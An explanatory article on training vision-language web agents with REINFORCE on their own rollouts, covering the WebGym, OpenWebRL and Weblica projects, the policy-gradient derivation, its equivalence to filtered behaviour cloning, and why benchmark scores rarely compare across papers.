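# Training visual web agents with REINFORCE on their own rollouts: what task-reward feedback can and cannot teach

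## What does it mean to train a web agent on its own attempts?

A visual web agent is a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text as input) that operates a web browser. It receives a screenshot of a page and outputs an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. Developers build these agents for errands that take a person several minutes of clicking, like finding a train connection or choosing a product under a price limit. A general-purpose model can do some of these errands without special training, but it often fails.

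Prompting changes a model's instructions but not its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Distillation and reinforcement learning both change the parameters. Distillation trains the model to reproduce what a stronger model did, while reinforcement learning lets the model attempt tasks itself and makes the actions that led to success more likely.

Training an agent on its own attempts is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, the simplest form, raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed. The training is on-policy when the attempts come from the current version of the model, not an older version or another model.

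### One task, from first screenshot to reward

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), a training environment for visual web agents, gives a typical request: compare the prices and specifications of two generations of AirPods on Apple's website. A program around the model, called the harness or scaffold, opens the site, takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the task. The model outputs a short sentence about what to do next, for instance that it should open the AirPods page, and then a command, such as a left click at a point 420 units across and 30 down. In *WebGym* both coordinates run from 0 to 1,000.

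The harness performs the click in a real browser and returns the next screenshot. The model can also type, scroll, wait, go back or go straight to a web address. It scrolls to the price of the newer AirPods, goes back, opens the page for the older ones and finds that price too. It finishes with the command "answer", which includes the comparison as text.

Researchers call the model in this role a policy. Given the task and what the agent has observed so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. This is written π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ, task), where aₜ is the action at step t and o₀ through oₜ are the observations. The harness draws each action at random according to these probabilities, so one attempt at a task may go through the menu and another through the search box. Training depends on this variation, because a model that always did the same thing would never find anything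 better.

A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, from the first page to the final answer or the step limit. Its horizon is either the number of steps it takes or the maximum number it may take. In their best training run, Bai and colleagues allowed 10 steps for easy tasks, 20 for medium and 30 for hard.

Once the rollout is over, a judge decides whether it succeeded. A program can judge tasks that have one fixed answer. Prices on a shop's site change, so for the AirPods task the judge is usually another vision-language model, which receives the task, the agent's answer and some of the screenshots. The judge's verdict sets the task reward, normally 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent gets no other feedback, such as credit for reaching the right page or a hint about which click went wrong.

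### What the screenshot leaves out

A screenshot shows only the part of a page that fits in the browser window. The effect of the next click also depends on things outside the picture, such as a filter the agent set three pages ago, the contents of the basket or the shop's stock records. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the browser and website state that determines what can follow each action. A good choice therefore depends on the history as well as the current screenshot.

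In the AirPods task, the price of the newer AirPods has left the screen by the time the agent reaches the page for the older ones. Passing every earlier screenshot back to the model at each step would keep that price available, but screenshots take up a lot of input. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open framework for training such agents on live sites, reports that a 30-step rollout can overflow even a model with room for 64,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images. Many agents therefore keep only the last few screenshots, usually three according to Bai and colleagues. Such an agent can lose the first price before it finds the second. It can also keep returning to the same pages, since nothing in its input shows that it has already tried them.

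Text can replace older screenshots and takes less compute to process. Bai and colleagues have the model write a running memory alongside each action, a short list with entries such as the price of product 1, and give it that list as input at the next step. Yang and colleagues keep only the newest screenshot but retain all of the model's earlier written reasoning. They also add short browser messages, such as a note that a scroll did not move the page.

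Both kinds of text mattered a good deal. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live sites, Yang and colleagues' agent solved 65.0% of tasks when trained with the full text history, 57.0% without the browser messages and 41.3% without the earlier reasoning. Adding a second screenshot made almost no difference on this benchmark (65.3%). A visual agent can find buttons by looking at the page and still rely on text for nearly everything it carries from one step to the next.

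### Live sites, copies and synthetic sites

Live websites have the full variety of the web, and users will want the agent to work on them. They also change between visits, load slowly and block automated visitors. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by their trained agent and attributed 51 to access and environment problems. In training, an attempt that fails because a page is blocked gets the same zero reward as a wrong answer unless the developers filter such cases out.

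Self-hosted copies of websites avoid most of these problems. WebArena and its visual counterpart VisualWebArena consist of imitation sites, including a shop and a forum, that researchers run on their own servers. Every agent gets the same pages, and a program can check the outcome. But a convincing replica of a modern site takes a lot of work to build, so these collections cover only a few domains.

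Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) tried two ways around that limit in *Weblica*, a project at Apple. One is caching, in which they record all the traffic between a browser and a real site, then replay it offline. Details such as timestamps change with every visit and would break the replay, so automatically written rules for each site remove them. Caching produced 15,600 environments, but it works only for sites that yield a stable recording, and the recordings never update.

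The other way is to have a coding agent write small synthetic websites from scratch, each built around a skill such as picking a date or filling in a form. The training set has 2,560 of these sites with 44,227 tasks. The sites respond in 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds before, partly because nothing has to cross a network. But they have no server behind them, and they are easier than real websites. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters solved 56.9% of held-out tasks on synthetic sites and 28.6% on Online-Mind2Web.

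Practice on synthetic sites still carried over to real ones. After training on synthetic sites, the same model reached 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, against 35.3% for a version trained only on cached real sites. On shopping tasks it scored slightly lower than that version, 34.2% against 35.8%, but the gap is small enough to be noise.

### The benchmarks, and why their scores rarely compare

Four test sets come up again and again in this field.

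- **MiniWoB** is a collection of miniature web pages, 160 by 210 pixels, with tasks such as ticking the right checkboxes or handling an email inbox. A program scores each attempt.
- **WebVoyager** has 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites.
- **Online-Mind2Web** has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Its creators, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, graded them by the number of steps a person needs: up to 5 for easy tasks, 6 to 10 for medium, 11 or more for hard.
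- **DeepShop** has 150 shopping tasks in which the agent must search, compare and choose under several constraints at once. The AirPods request is a mild version of these.

A high score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a high score on another. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately naive agent that types one query into Google, opens a result and checks whether the answer is there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

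Two published scores on the same benchmark may measure different things. The table shows how much a score on Online-Mind2Web varies when the agent's underlying model stays the same and something around it changes. The scaffold figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran a dozen language models through two harnesses.

| What changed | Model or agent | Success rates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
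| The judge | Operator, OpenAI's browser agent | 61.3% by human annotators; 71.8% by a judge built on GPT-4o; 58.3% by the same judge built on o4-mini | Xue and colleagues |
| The step limit | Google's Gemini 3 Flash | 34.8% with 30 steps; 44.8% with 100 | Yang and colleagues |
| The scaffold | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% in SeeAct; 40.0% in Browser-Use | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| The number of attempts | Weblica-8B | 39.2% with one; 50.3% if either of two may succeed; 60.5% with four | Kar and colleagues |

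The judge row is the most awkward, because all three numbers describe the same rollouts. If a paper reports a 10-point gain under a different judge, the agent may not have improved at all.

Retries are harder to spot. Kar and colleagues point out that the published scores of two well-known open agents, Fara-7B and MolmoWeb-8B, were measured with up to 5 and 10 retries per task, respectively, meant for attempts that failed because of the website. This is less generous than counting a task as solved if any of several full attempts succeeds (the table's last row), but it still raises the scores, and outsiders cannot work out by how much.

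Websites also change. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original 2023 Mind2Web dataset, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. If Apple stops selling the older AirPods, the example task changes its meaning or becomes impossible, so an agent tested after that date takes a different test. Yang and colleagues used a 595-task version of WebVoyager in which other researchers had removed infeasible tasks and updated dated ones. Scores on this version are not exactly comparable with scores on the original 643 tasks.

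Comparing an agent before and after training within one paper is safer than comparing final scores across papers. Kar and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that scored 28.6% on Online-Mind2Web. Yang and colleagues started from a version of the same size that writes out longer reasoning and scored 38.7% in their harness, so the two projects were ten points apart before any training. Their final scores, 39.2% and 67.0%, differ by almost 28 points, while their gains, 10.6 and 28.3 points, differ by about 18. The gains are still an imperfect measure of method, since a lenient judge can inflate them and the two training recipes differ in many ways.

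### From World of Bits to language-model agents

Training web agents on their own attempts is older than language-model agents. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform where agents completed web tasks through low-level mouse and keyboard actions. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real sites, and the researchers cached the traffic so the tasks could be repeated offline, much as Kar and colleagues did nine years later. They trained their agents by imitating the demonstrations (behavioural cloning) and by reinforcement learning. MiniWoB comes from this project. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the team behind ChatGPT agent used "World of Bits 2" as the codename for its computer-use part.

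These early agents struggled with sparse reward. If a page has 20 things to click and a task needs four correct clicks in a row, random clicking succeeds on average once in 160,000 attempts. When the reward comes only at the end, nearly every attempt gets the same failure signal, so the agent has little to learn from. Researchers usually dealt with this by first training the agent to imitate demonstrations, but a few demonstrations cover only a small fraction of the situations a website can produce.

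Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, used demonstrations differently, extracting rough recipes, or workflows, from each one. One such recipe is to click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, and click "Send". The recipe does not specify which email or which box. During practice the agent tried only actions that fitted some recipe, and it learned through a variant of REINFORCE which recipes tended to succeed. The researchers stored the successful attempts and used them to train a more capable neural network.

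The method needed 3 to 10 demonstrations per task, compared with about 200 for the 2017 system. It reached 99% success on an email task, against 43% for the same network trained by imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. On a task with many checkboxes, it reached 84%, against 0%. But success stayed at 0% on a task that required acting on every matching post in a social media feed and took up to 12 steps.

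A large pretrained model that already solves a quarter of its tasks produces successes from the first day of training, without recipes. Two systems from late 2024 were among the first to build on this, and Yang and colleagues' survey of earlier work treats them as opposite approaches. WebRL, by Qi, Liu and colleagues, read the text of web pages, practised on self-hosted sites and was rewarded by a judge model trained for the purpose. PAE (Proposer-Agent-Evaluator), by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, used screenshots, practised on the open web and relied on an off-the-shelf model prompted to act as judge.

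PAE also generated about 128,000 practice tasks. Bai and colleagues object that these covered only 13 websites and that some may have been impossible to solve. They kept PAE's learning rule, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate its successful ones, but applied it to tasks from more than 127,000 websites.

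## How does REINFORCE turn a success into a change in the model?

When the reward is always 1 or 0 and nothing is subtracted from it, REINFORCE pushes the model in the same direction as training it to imitate its own successful attempts. Bai and colleagues are therefore right to call their training rule REINFORCE, even though it looks more like copying than reinforcement learning. A short derivation shows why the directions match.

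### From the success rate to a gradient

The quantity to improve is the model's success rate. For a single task, call it J. It is a sum over every rollout τ that could happen, with the reward R(τ) weighted by the probability P(τ) that the current model produces that rollout:

J = Σ P(τ) × R(τ)

These probabilities depend on the model's parameters. The gradient, written ∇J, is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which success would rise as that parameter increased. Moving all the parameters a small distance along the gradient raises J. The difficulty is finding ∇J without knowing every possible rollout.

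A rollout's probability is a product. The site shows a first page, the model picks an action, the site returns another page, and so on. Leaving out the task, which stays the same throughout:

P(τ) = P(o₀) × π(a₀ | o₀) × P(o₁ | o₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | o₀, o₁) × …

The π factors come from the model. In the AirPods task, one of them is the probability that the model clicks the menu entry for AirPods. The other factors, such as the probability that Apple's server returns the product page and not an error, come from the website and are unknown.

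Taking the gradient of J gives Σ ∇P(τ) × R(τ). Running the agent many times does not estimate this sum, because its terms are not weighted by how often each rollout occurs. A rule from calculus repairs this. The gradient of log P is ∇P divided by P, so ∇P equals P × ∇log P. Substituting that in gives:

∇J = Σ P(τ) × R(τ) × ∇log P(τ)

The sum now weights each rollout by its probability, so it is an average over rollouts. To estimate it, the trainer runs the agent several times, computes R × ∇log P for each rollout and takes the mean.

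One step remains, since P(τ) still contains the unknown website factors. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so log P(τ) splits into one term for each action and one for each response from the site. The site's terms do not contain the model's parameters. Apple's server responds to a click in the same way whatever network produced it, so the gradient of those terms is zero and they drop out:

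∇J = average of R(τ) × [∇log π(a₀ | o₀) + ∇log π(a₁ | o₀, o₁) + …]

The trainer can compute the update without a model of how websites behave. It needs only the judge's reward and the probabilities the network assigns to its own actions.

This result comes from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which named REINFORCE after its update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, which may be zero. The characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Williams proved that if all parameters share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the true gradient. He extended the proof to episodes that,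 like a web agent's, have a single reward at the end.

The website still affects learning, because it helps determine which attempts happen and which succeed. The proof also assumes that the site responds with the same probabilities throughout training. Live sites change, which breaks this assumption and shifts the success rate that training tries to raise. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent to operate Android phones from screenshots during the first three days of June. It then froze one copy and kept training another on fresh attempts from 7 to 11 June. The frozen copy gradually got worse at shopping tasks as sites and apps changed, while the other held its level. In *WebGym*, the share of blocked attempts grew during training, so the researchers kept a list of sites to avoid.

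An "action" in these formulas includes both the model's written thought and its command, and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of all their tokens. A success therefore makes the thoughts more likely as well as the commands. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared their agent with a version that output commands without thoughts. That version also improved on the tasks it practised, but did much worse than the agent with thoughts on test tasks written by people. The comparison does not separate the benefit of having thoughts from the benefit of training them.

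### One action, ten attempts

Suppose that on some page the model clicks "Compare" with probability 0.2, and that only "Compare" leads to success. The network outputs a raw score z, called a logit, and a fixed formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts it into the probability of clicking "Compare". A logit of −1.39 gives 0.2.

For this formula, Williams gives the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit as y − p, where y is 1 if the model took the action and 0 if it did not. With p = 0.2, clicking "Compare" gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and not clicking it gives 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. REINFORCE multiplies this gradient by the reward.

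The model makes ten attempts and succeeds twice, as expected at p = 0.2. Each success contributes 1 × 0.8 and each failure contributes 0 × (−0.2) = 0, so the average push on the logit is 2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.16. This matches the exact slope of the success rate with respect to the logit. The success rate here is p, so its slope is p × (1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

With a learning rate of 1, the logit rises from −1.39 to −1.23 and the probability of "Compare" from 20% to 22.7%. If the actions in every later batch also occurred in proportion to their current probabilities, the seventh update would raise the probability of "Compare" to about 52%. The updates don't directly penalize the alternatives, but they become less likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

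In a real model, each logit is computed from billions of parameters, and backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works out how each one contributed. Williams showed that REINFORCE combines with backpropagation when only the network's outputs are random. Language models meet this condition because they compute their probabilities deterministically and then draw a token at random. The model uses the same parameters on every page, so an update that makes "Compare" more likely on one page also changes what the model does on others. Practice on one site can therefore help or harm performance on another.

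The share of successes in a batch seldom matches the underlying success rate exactly. Ten attempts at a task with a 20% success rate all fail about 11% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from them.

A different problem arises when two actions can both succeed. Suppose the search box leads to the right train 80% of the time and the menu 40% of the time. Each menu success makes the model more likely to choose the menu, although it is the worse route. On average the search box gains, but a lucky run of menu successes early on can make the search box so rare that the model hardly ever tries it again. Williams points out that with 0/1 rewards and no baseline, his rule for two actions is the same as an older one called "linear reward-inaction", which updates only after a reward. That rule always settles on one action eventually, with some chance that it is the worse one. He conjectured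 that this chance is usually small. He also reported that subtracting a running average of past rewards greatly speeds up learning (see the section on noisy updates).

### The objective in WebGym

Bai and colleagues state their training objective for whole rollouts. In words, it is to maximise the average, over tasks and over the model's own attempts, of

[log π(a₀ | o₀, task) + log π(a₁ | o₀, o₁, task) + …] × 1[R = 1]

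The last factor is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it did not. There is no baseline, so no attempt receives a negative weight.

To use the formula, the trainer first collects the attempts, then treats them as fixed data and changes the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. With the attempts fixed, the gradient of the formula is the REINFORCE gradient derived above. If the attempts could change with the parameters, a model that failed every task would get the highest possible score, zero, because log-probabilities are never above zero.

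Bai and colleagues expected that a baseline, which would give failures a negative weight, could only improve results. They left it out because training was more stable with positive weights alone, which let them run experiments faster. Their concern about stability is reasonable because a log-probability can be lowered without limit, whereas updates that raise an action's probability shrink as it approaches 1. Lowering one action's probability also doesn't specify which action should replace it.

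### Why this is the same as imitating successes

*WebGym* uses an imitation rule from PAE known as online filtered behaviour cloning. Imitating an action means raising its log-probability, and "online" means that the updated model makes the next round of attempts.

REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each attempt by its reward. A failure has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the sum, whether the trainer includes it or deletes it beforehand. Each success has a weight of 1, so REINFORCE adds up the same terms as cloning the successes.

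Without the filter, a model would learn nothing by imitating itself. For the ten attempts in the example, the table shows how the push on the logit of "Compare" depends on the treatment of successes and failures.

| Treatment of the ten attempts | Total push from 2 successes | Total push from 8 failures | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all of them | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 8 × (−0.2) = −1.6 | 0 |
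| Success = 1, failure = 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Success = 0, failure = −1 | 0 | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Success = 1, failure = 0, averaged over successes only | 1.6 | none | 0.80 |

If the model imitated all of its own attempts equally, the updates would cancel out on average, so all of the learning comes from selecting which attempts to imitate. The third row shows that failures contribute nothing only because they score 0. If success scored 0 and failure −1, the successes would contribute nothing and the failures would produce the same average update. Yang and colleagues mix the two schemes by scoring an attempt −1 if it ends because the model repeatedly wrote commands that the browser could not execute, and 0 if it fails in an ordinary way.

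Zhou and colleagues chose filtered cloning because the reward was either 0 or 1 and because the difficulty of running thousands of browsers at once made the simplest available algorithm attractive.

In *DigiRL*, filtered cloning was the strongest baseline. It reached 57.8% on shopping tasks, averaged over two runs, and *DigiRL*'s own algorithm reached 67.2%. Both methods imitate a filtered set of actions, but plain filtered cloning filters only by whether the attempt succeeded, while *DigiRL*'s algorithm uses learned estimates of how promising each situation was. *DigiRL* also tested a softer version that weighted every action by its estimated value. Even after extensive tuning, it did about as well as keeping some actions and dropping the rest. All of these rules are forms of weighted imitation, and they differ in who or what sets the weights.

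### Averaging over the successes only

Cloning and REINFORCE differ only in the number used to divide the total. REINFORCE divides by the number of attempts, including failures. In cloning, the trainer has deleted the failures and so will usually divide by the number of successes, as in the last row of the table, which makes the push 0.80 instead of 0.16.

The larger number is the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate, ∇log J. It equals ∇J divided by J, which here is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. Both gradients point in the same direction, but dividing by the number of successes makes the step larger when successes are rare, as a higher learning rate would.

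Dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts only rescales the gradient for a single task, or for a whole batch with one divisor. But if the trainer averages each task's successes separately, a task that the model solves 5% of the time has its gradient multiplied by 20, and one that it solves 80% of the time by 1.25. This gives more weight to hard tasks, where the few successes are also more likely to be flukes or errors by the judge.

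The settings that Bai and colleagues list suggest that they use something close to a single divisor for the whole batch. Each iteration trains on a fixed number of samples (1,800 in their preferred setting), so the amount of training does not shrink in a round with few successes. They sample tasks uniformly from nearly 300,000, so few tasks come up twice, and a separate average for each task would hardly be possible. They also cap the overall size of each gradient, which makes the divisor matter even less.

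### Where practice leaves the textbook

Williams's theorem applies when the attempts come from the current model and each has its proper weight. *WebGym* departs from these conditions in several ways, mostly to get more training out of attempts that are slow to collect.

The largest departure from standard REINFORCE is that the trainer keeps attempts from the last four iterations in a buffer and draws training samples from it, favouring recent ones. Some of the data therefore comes from models up to three updates old. The textbook correction multiplies each old sample by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The objective in *WebGym* omits this ratio, which can drift far from 1 on long tasks. If each action in a 13-step attempt has become 5% more likely, the whole attempt has become 1.9 times as likely.

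The updates from imitating every attempt average out to zero only when the attempts come from the model in training. Without the ratio, older attempts also pull the model back a little towards its earlier behaviour, and the success filter has to outweigh that pull. With a learning rate of one millionth and a preference for recent data, the pull is probably weak, but Bai and colleagues did not report a comparison with a strictly on-policy run. Yang and colleagues include the ratio for every token, and they stop pushing a token's probability up once its ratio exceeds 1.28 or down once it falls below 0.8.

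The trainer also uses each sample about twice. The evidence for reuse comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared one, two and three passes over each batch using GRPO, an algorithm that weighs each attempt against others at the same task. One pass learned slowly and two gave the best results. With three, the training reward stayed high while success on the test tasks peaked early and then fell, as one would expect if the model were fitting the details of a stale batch. Their result supports using samples twice, though it comes from a method with ratios and limits that *WebGym* lacks.

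A less visible departure is that, during practice, *WebGym* samples each token from only the model's two most likely options. This avoids garbled commands, but the agent can never try an option the model ranks third, however good it is, so REINFORCE can't strengthen it. The restriction also breaks the cancellation in the table's first row. Suppose the model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Practice draws only the first two, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. If the trainer then raises log-probabilities under the full model, as the written objective implies, the third option becomes less likely even when the first two are no better. The agent's choices then concentrate on fewer options with each round, partly for reasons unrelated to success.

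Finally, in successful attempts, the trainer skips steps that left the screenshot unchanged. The textbook rule gives every action in a successful attempt the same weight, including useless ones. The section on credit among steps examines how much this filter helps.

None of these changes is unusual in reinforcement learning for language models. But when they are combined, the proof no longer guarantees that the average update follows the gradient of the success rate, so experiments have to show whether the method works.

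### Does the label matter?

In their table of earlier systems, Yang and colleagues list both *WebGym* and PAE under "Online Filtered BC" (behaviour cloning) and describe the reinforcement learning in both as limited. The classification is fair, because neither system learns from failures or compares attempts at the same task, while *OpenWebRL* does both. Hao Bai and Tong Zhang co-wrote both *WebGym* and *OpenWebRL*, so the classification is hardly hostile. Bai and colleagues also point out that their rule is equivalent to filtered behaviour cloning, and at one point call it the filtered cloning loss.

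The update is the same whether it is called behaviour cloning or REINFORCE, but the name affects what a reader expects. "Behaviour cloning" may lead a reader to expect a model that can at best match a fixed teacher. Here the model learns from its own better attempts, which improve as it does, so there is no such fixed ceiling. However, it cannot imitate a success it never produces. "REINFORCE" may lead a reader to expect a guarantee that the buffer and the restricted sampling have weakened.

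The label matters most when researchers compare "reinforcement learning" with "imitation". Yang and colleagues trained a filtered-cloning baseline from the same starting model as their GRPO agent. The baseline's training reward was competitive at first, but its success rate on test tasks, excluding attempts that the website or browser had cut short, declined steadily and ended below 30%, while the GRPO agent's passed 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitating successful attempts is not enough and that reinforcement learning updates are needed. But filtered cloning is itself REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward, so the experiment shows only that one way of weighting the agent's own attempts did better than another, not that reinforcement learning beats imitation.

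Even that conclusion needs some caution, because besides using different weights, the baseline lacked the GRPO agent's procedure of collecting attempts until the batch holds a set number of tasks with mixed results. Filtered cloning also doesn't always collapse. In *DigiRL*, it raised a phone agent's success rate on shopping tasks from 17.7% after training on human demonstrations to 57.8%.

Repetition may explain part of the difference. In the main run by Yang and colleagues, the agent made about 54,000 attempts at about 2,200 tasks, roughly 25 per task, and the baseline used the same setup. When Bai and colleagues trained on a mix that kept returning to a small pool of hard tasks, success on their test tasks began to fall after 36,000 to 42,000 attempts. They attributed the fall to overfitting, and it did not appear when they trained only on easy tasks, which are far more numerous. A rule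 that only strengthens past successes may make the model especially prone to memorising them. Running the cloning baseline on a much larger set of tasks would test this.

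## How far did plain REINFORCE raise success on unseen websites?

In the *WebGym* experiment (Bai and colleagues, CVPR 2026), success-only REINFORCE raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, all on websites that were not in the training set. The Instruct model is the version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that acts without writing out long reasoning first.

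A gain of 16.7 points on that many tasks is far too large to be luck, but its causes are less certain. Bai and colleagues compared runs with several mixes of tasks and two sets of step limits, and they drew a lesson from each difference. Some of those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Where the tasks came from

Bai and colleagues merged ten existing collections of web tasks, two of which supplied nearly all the tasks. InSTA-v3 has 146,441 tasks, almost all on different websites, and PAE's 13-website set has 128,499. The other eight collections, including Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, have fewer than 6,000 tasks in total. After setting aside the test sites and adding easier variants of some tasks, they had 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites.

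About half of the tasks are on just 20 websites, mostly the ones from PAE. With uniform sampling, an agent spends about half of its practice on those 20 sites and the rest on sites it will probably visit once. Bai and colleagues say this balance is intentional, because frequent sites give repetition and rare ones give variety. If the model learns only from successful attempts, any impossible tasks from PAE waste attempts but do not mislead it, as long as the judge recognises the failures.

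The test set has one task per website, and Bai and colleagues deleted every training task on those 1,167 sites. They built this split themselves because existing benchmarks share websites, so holding out a whole benchmark would not have kept its sites out of training. Tasks from Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop can therefore appear in the training set, so neither benchmark is a held-out test of this agent. The 42.9% score is not comparable with other agents' scores on Online-Mind2Web.

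The base model may have seen some of the "unseen" test sites in its original training, although it would have had the same advantage when it scored 26.2%. The agent also doesn't have to stay on the unseen site where a task begins. It can go to any web address, and is instructed to switch to another relevant site if it meets a CAPTCHA, a test designed to keep out bots.

*AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same tasks and test set, gives an example from an agent trained with a different rule. The task was to use map data to find the most common tree species in Central Park. New York's parks website refused access, so the agent turned to Wikipedia, read that the park has some of the largest remaining stands of American elms, and answered "American elms". The judge accepted the answer. An agent that learns to fall back on Wikipedia or a search engine can score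 higher on unseen websites without getting better at operating them.

### Difficulty as a count of facts

Bai and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write a rubric for every task. The rubric lists the facts that a successful attempt must establish, sorted into groups, and the number of facts determines the task's difficulty. Tasks with one to three facts are easy, those with four to six are medium, and those with seven or more are hard. Finding the date of the next Baden Marathon is easy because it has one fact. Finding the recommended daily food for an adult British Shorthair cat on a pet-food site is medium because it has five: the cat's breed, age, weight and activity level, and the amount of food. About 80% of the training tasks are easy and about 3% are hard.

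The number of facts in a rubric depends on how much the request specifies, which is only loosely related to how long the task takes. Among attempts that reached an answer, excluding very long ones, easy tasks took 7.8 steps on average, medium tasks 9.9 and hard tasks 11.9. The cat rubric even counts "adult" and "over 12 months" as separate facts, although they are the same condition.

Hard tasks are a problem for success-only REINFORCE because the reward is 1 only if every fact holds. Suppose an agent gets each fact right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete a three-fact task 34% of the time and a nine-fact task 4% of the time, so it needs about 25 attempts at the nine-fact task to get one success to learn from.

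Bai and colleagues therefore split some of the harder tasks into easier ones. One example asks for an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a Chopin Competition prize winner, with details of the pianist and the event. Its nine facts fall into three groups: two on which concerts are eligible, three on the pianist, and four on the concert's date, city, venue and web page. GPT-4o writes new tasks from combinations of these groups, such as the pianist alone (three facts) or the pianist and the event details (seven facts). Each combination must leave out at least one group, to make it easier than the original, and include a group of three or more facts, to keep it from being trivial. The concert task produces five variants.

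This procedure added 33,497 tasks, about 11% of the training set. Bai and colleagues argue that the variants give the agent rewards more often and are well defined whenever the original task is. However, all of their runs include the variants, so how much the variants contribute is unknown.

### The gain by difficulty

In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai and colleagues split the *WebGym* result by difficulty.

| Success on the test set | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
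|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| After training | 50.9% | 24.1% | 4.8% | 42.9% |

Judging from the untrained models' overall and per-level scores, the test set is roughly 75% easy, 15% medium and 10% hard tasks. With that mix, easy tasks account for about 14 of the 16.7 points gained. Success on medium tasks more than doubled, but the agent still fails three quarters of them. The test set has around a hundred hard tasks, so a 4.8% success rate on them is about five tasks.

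The untrained model solved none of the hard test tasks, and the trained agent solved five. With REINFORCE, a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so the agent probably learned most of what it needed for those five on easier tasks.

In the conference programme's abstract, Bai and colleagues report different figures, with nearly 1 million tasks and an improvement from 21.8% to 28.5%. In the proceedings abstract, they report nearly 300,000 tasks and an improvement from 26.2% to 42.9%. The published supplement, which lists the score of every run, has the same 26.2% and 42.9%. These published figures supersede the programme's, which probably date from an earlier version of the work.

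### Which practice tasks helped

Every run in the next table started from the same untrained model and used the same learning rule. The step limits are listed for easy, medium and hard tasks, in that order.

| Run | Easy : medium : hard in practice | Step limits | Peak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the topics removed | 2 : 5 : 3 | 15, 30, 45 | 31.0% |
| Biased to hard tasks | 2 : 5 : 3 | 15, 30, 45 | 34.5% |
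| Only medium tasks | 0 : 1 : 0 | 15, 30, 45 | 35.0% |
| Only easy tasks | 1 : 0 : 0 | 15, 30, 45 | 36.9% |
| Uniform sampling | about 25 : 5 : 1 | 15, 30, 45 | 38.2% |
| Uniform sampling, shorter limits | about 25 : 5 : 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 42.9% |

Bai and colleagues leave out the medium-only run and present the other five as a sequence that adds breadth, then size, then depth, then control of the horizon. The four gains cannot be read as separate contributions that add up to the total, because the runs are alternatives and don't build on one another as the labels suggest. The "size" step, from the hard-biased mix to easy tasks only, removes all medium and hard tasks, and the "depth" step puts some of them back. Bai and colleagues also did not remove topics under uniform sampling or try the shorter limits with another mix.

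For the lowest-scoring run, Bai and colleagues randomly removed half of the subdomains (topics such as shopping, news or sports). This left 53% of the tasks, and peak success fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. They attribute the drop to reduced variety and rule out repeated tasks as the cause, because the agent made 36,000 attempts and about 150,000 tasks remained.

That argument holds for the pool as a whole but is weaker for its hard tasks. The 2:5:3 mix sends 30% of attempts, or about 10,800, to hard tasks, and half of the topics would contain only about 5,000 hard tasks. The run also mixes two effects, because the agent had less variety in its practice and no practice on some topics that probably appear in the test set. Scoring the kept and removed topics separately would show whether variety helps on unfamiliar topics or whether agents just do better on topics they have practised.

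**Repeated hard tasks.** Research on reasoning in language models had suggested that a bias towards harder problems speeds up learning, so Bai and colleagues first trained with that bias. This was the run in which test success began to fall after 36,000 to 42,000 attempts, which they blame on overfitting to the hard tasks. They argue that easy tasks generalise better because they cover far more websites, whereas in mathematics very hard problems can be written for every area.

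The small number of attempts makes this explanation less convincing. The full training set has roughly 9,400 hard tasks, so the agent had tried each one only a little more than once on average when the decline began. Nearly all of those attempts must have failed, since even the best agent solves only 4.8% of hard test tasks. The learning rule uses only successful attempts, so the model had very little from the hard tasks to memorise.

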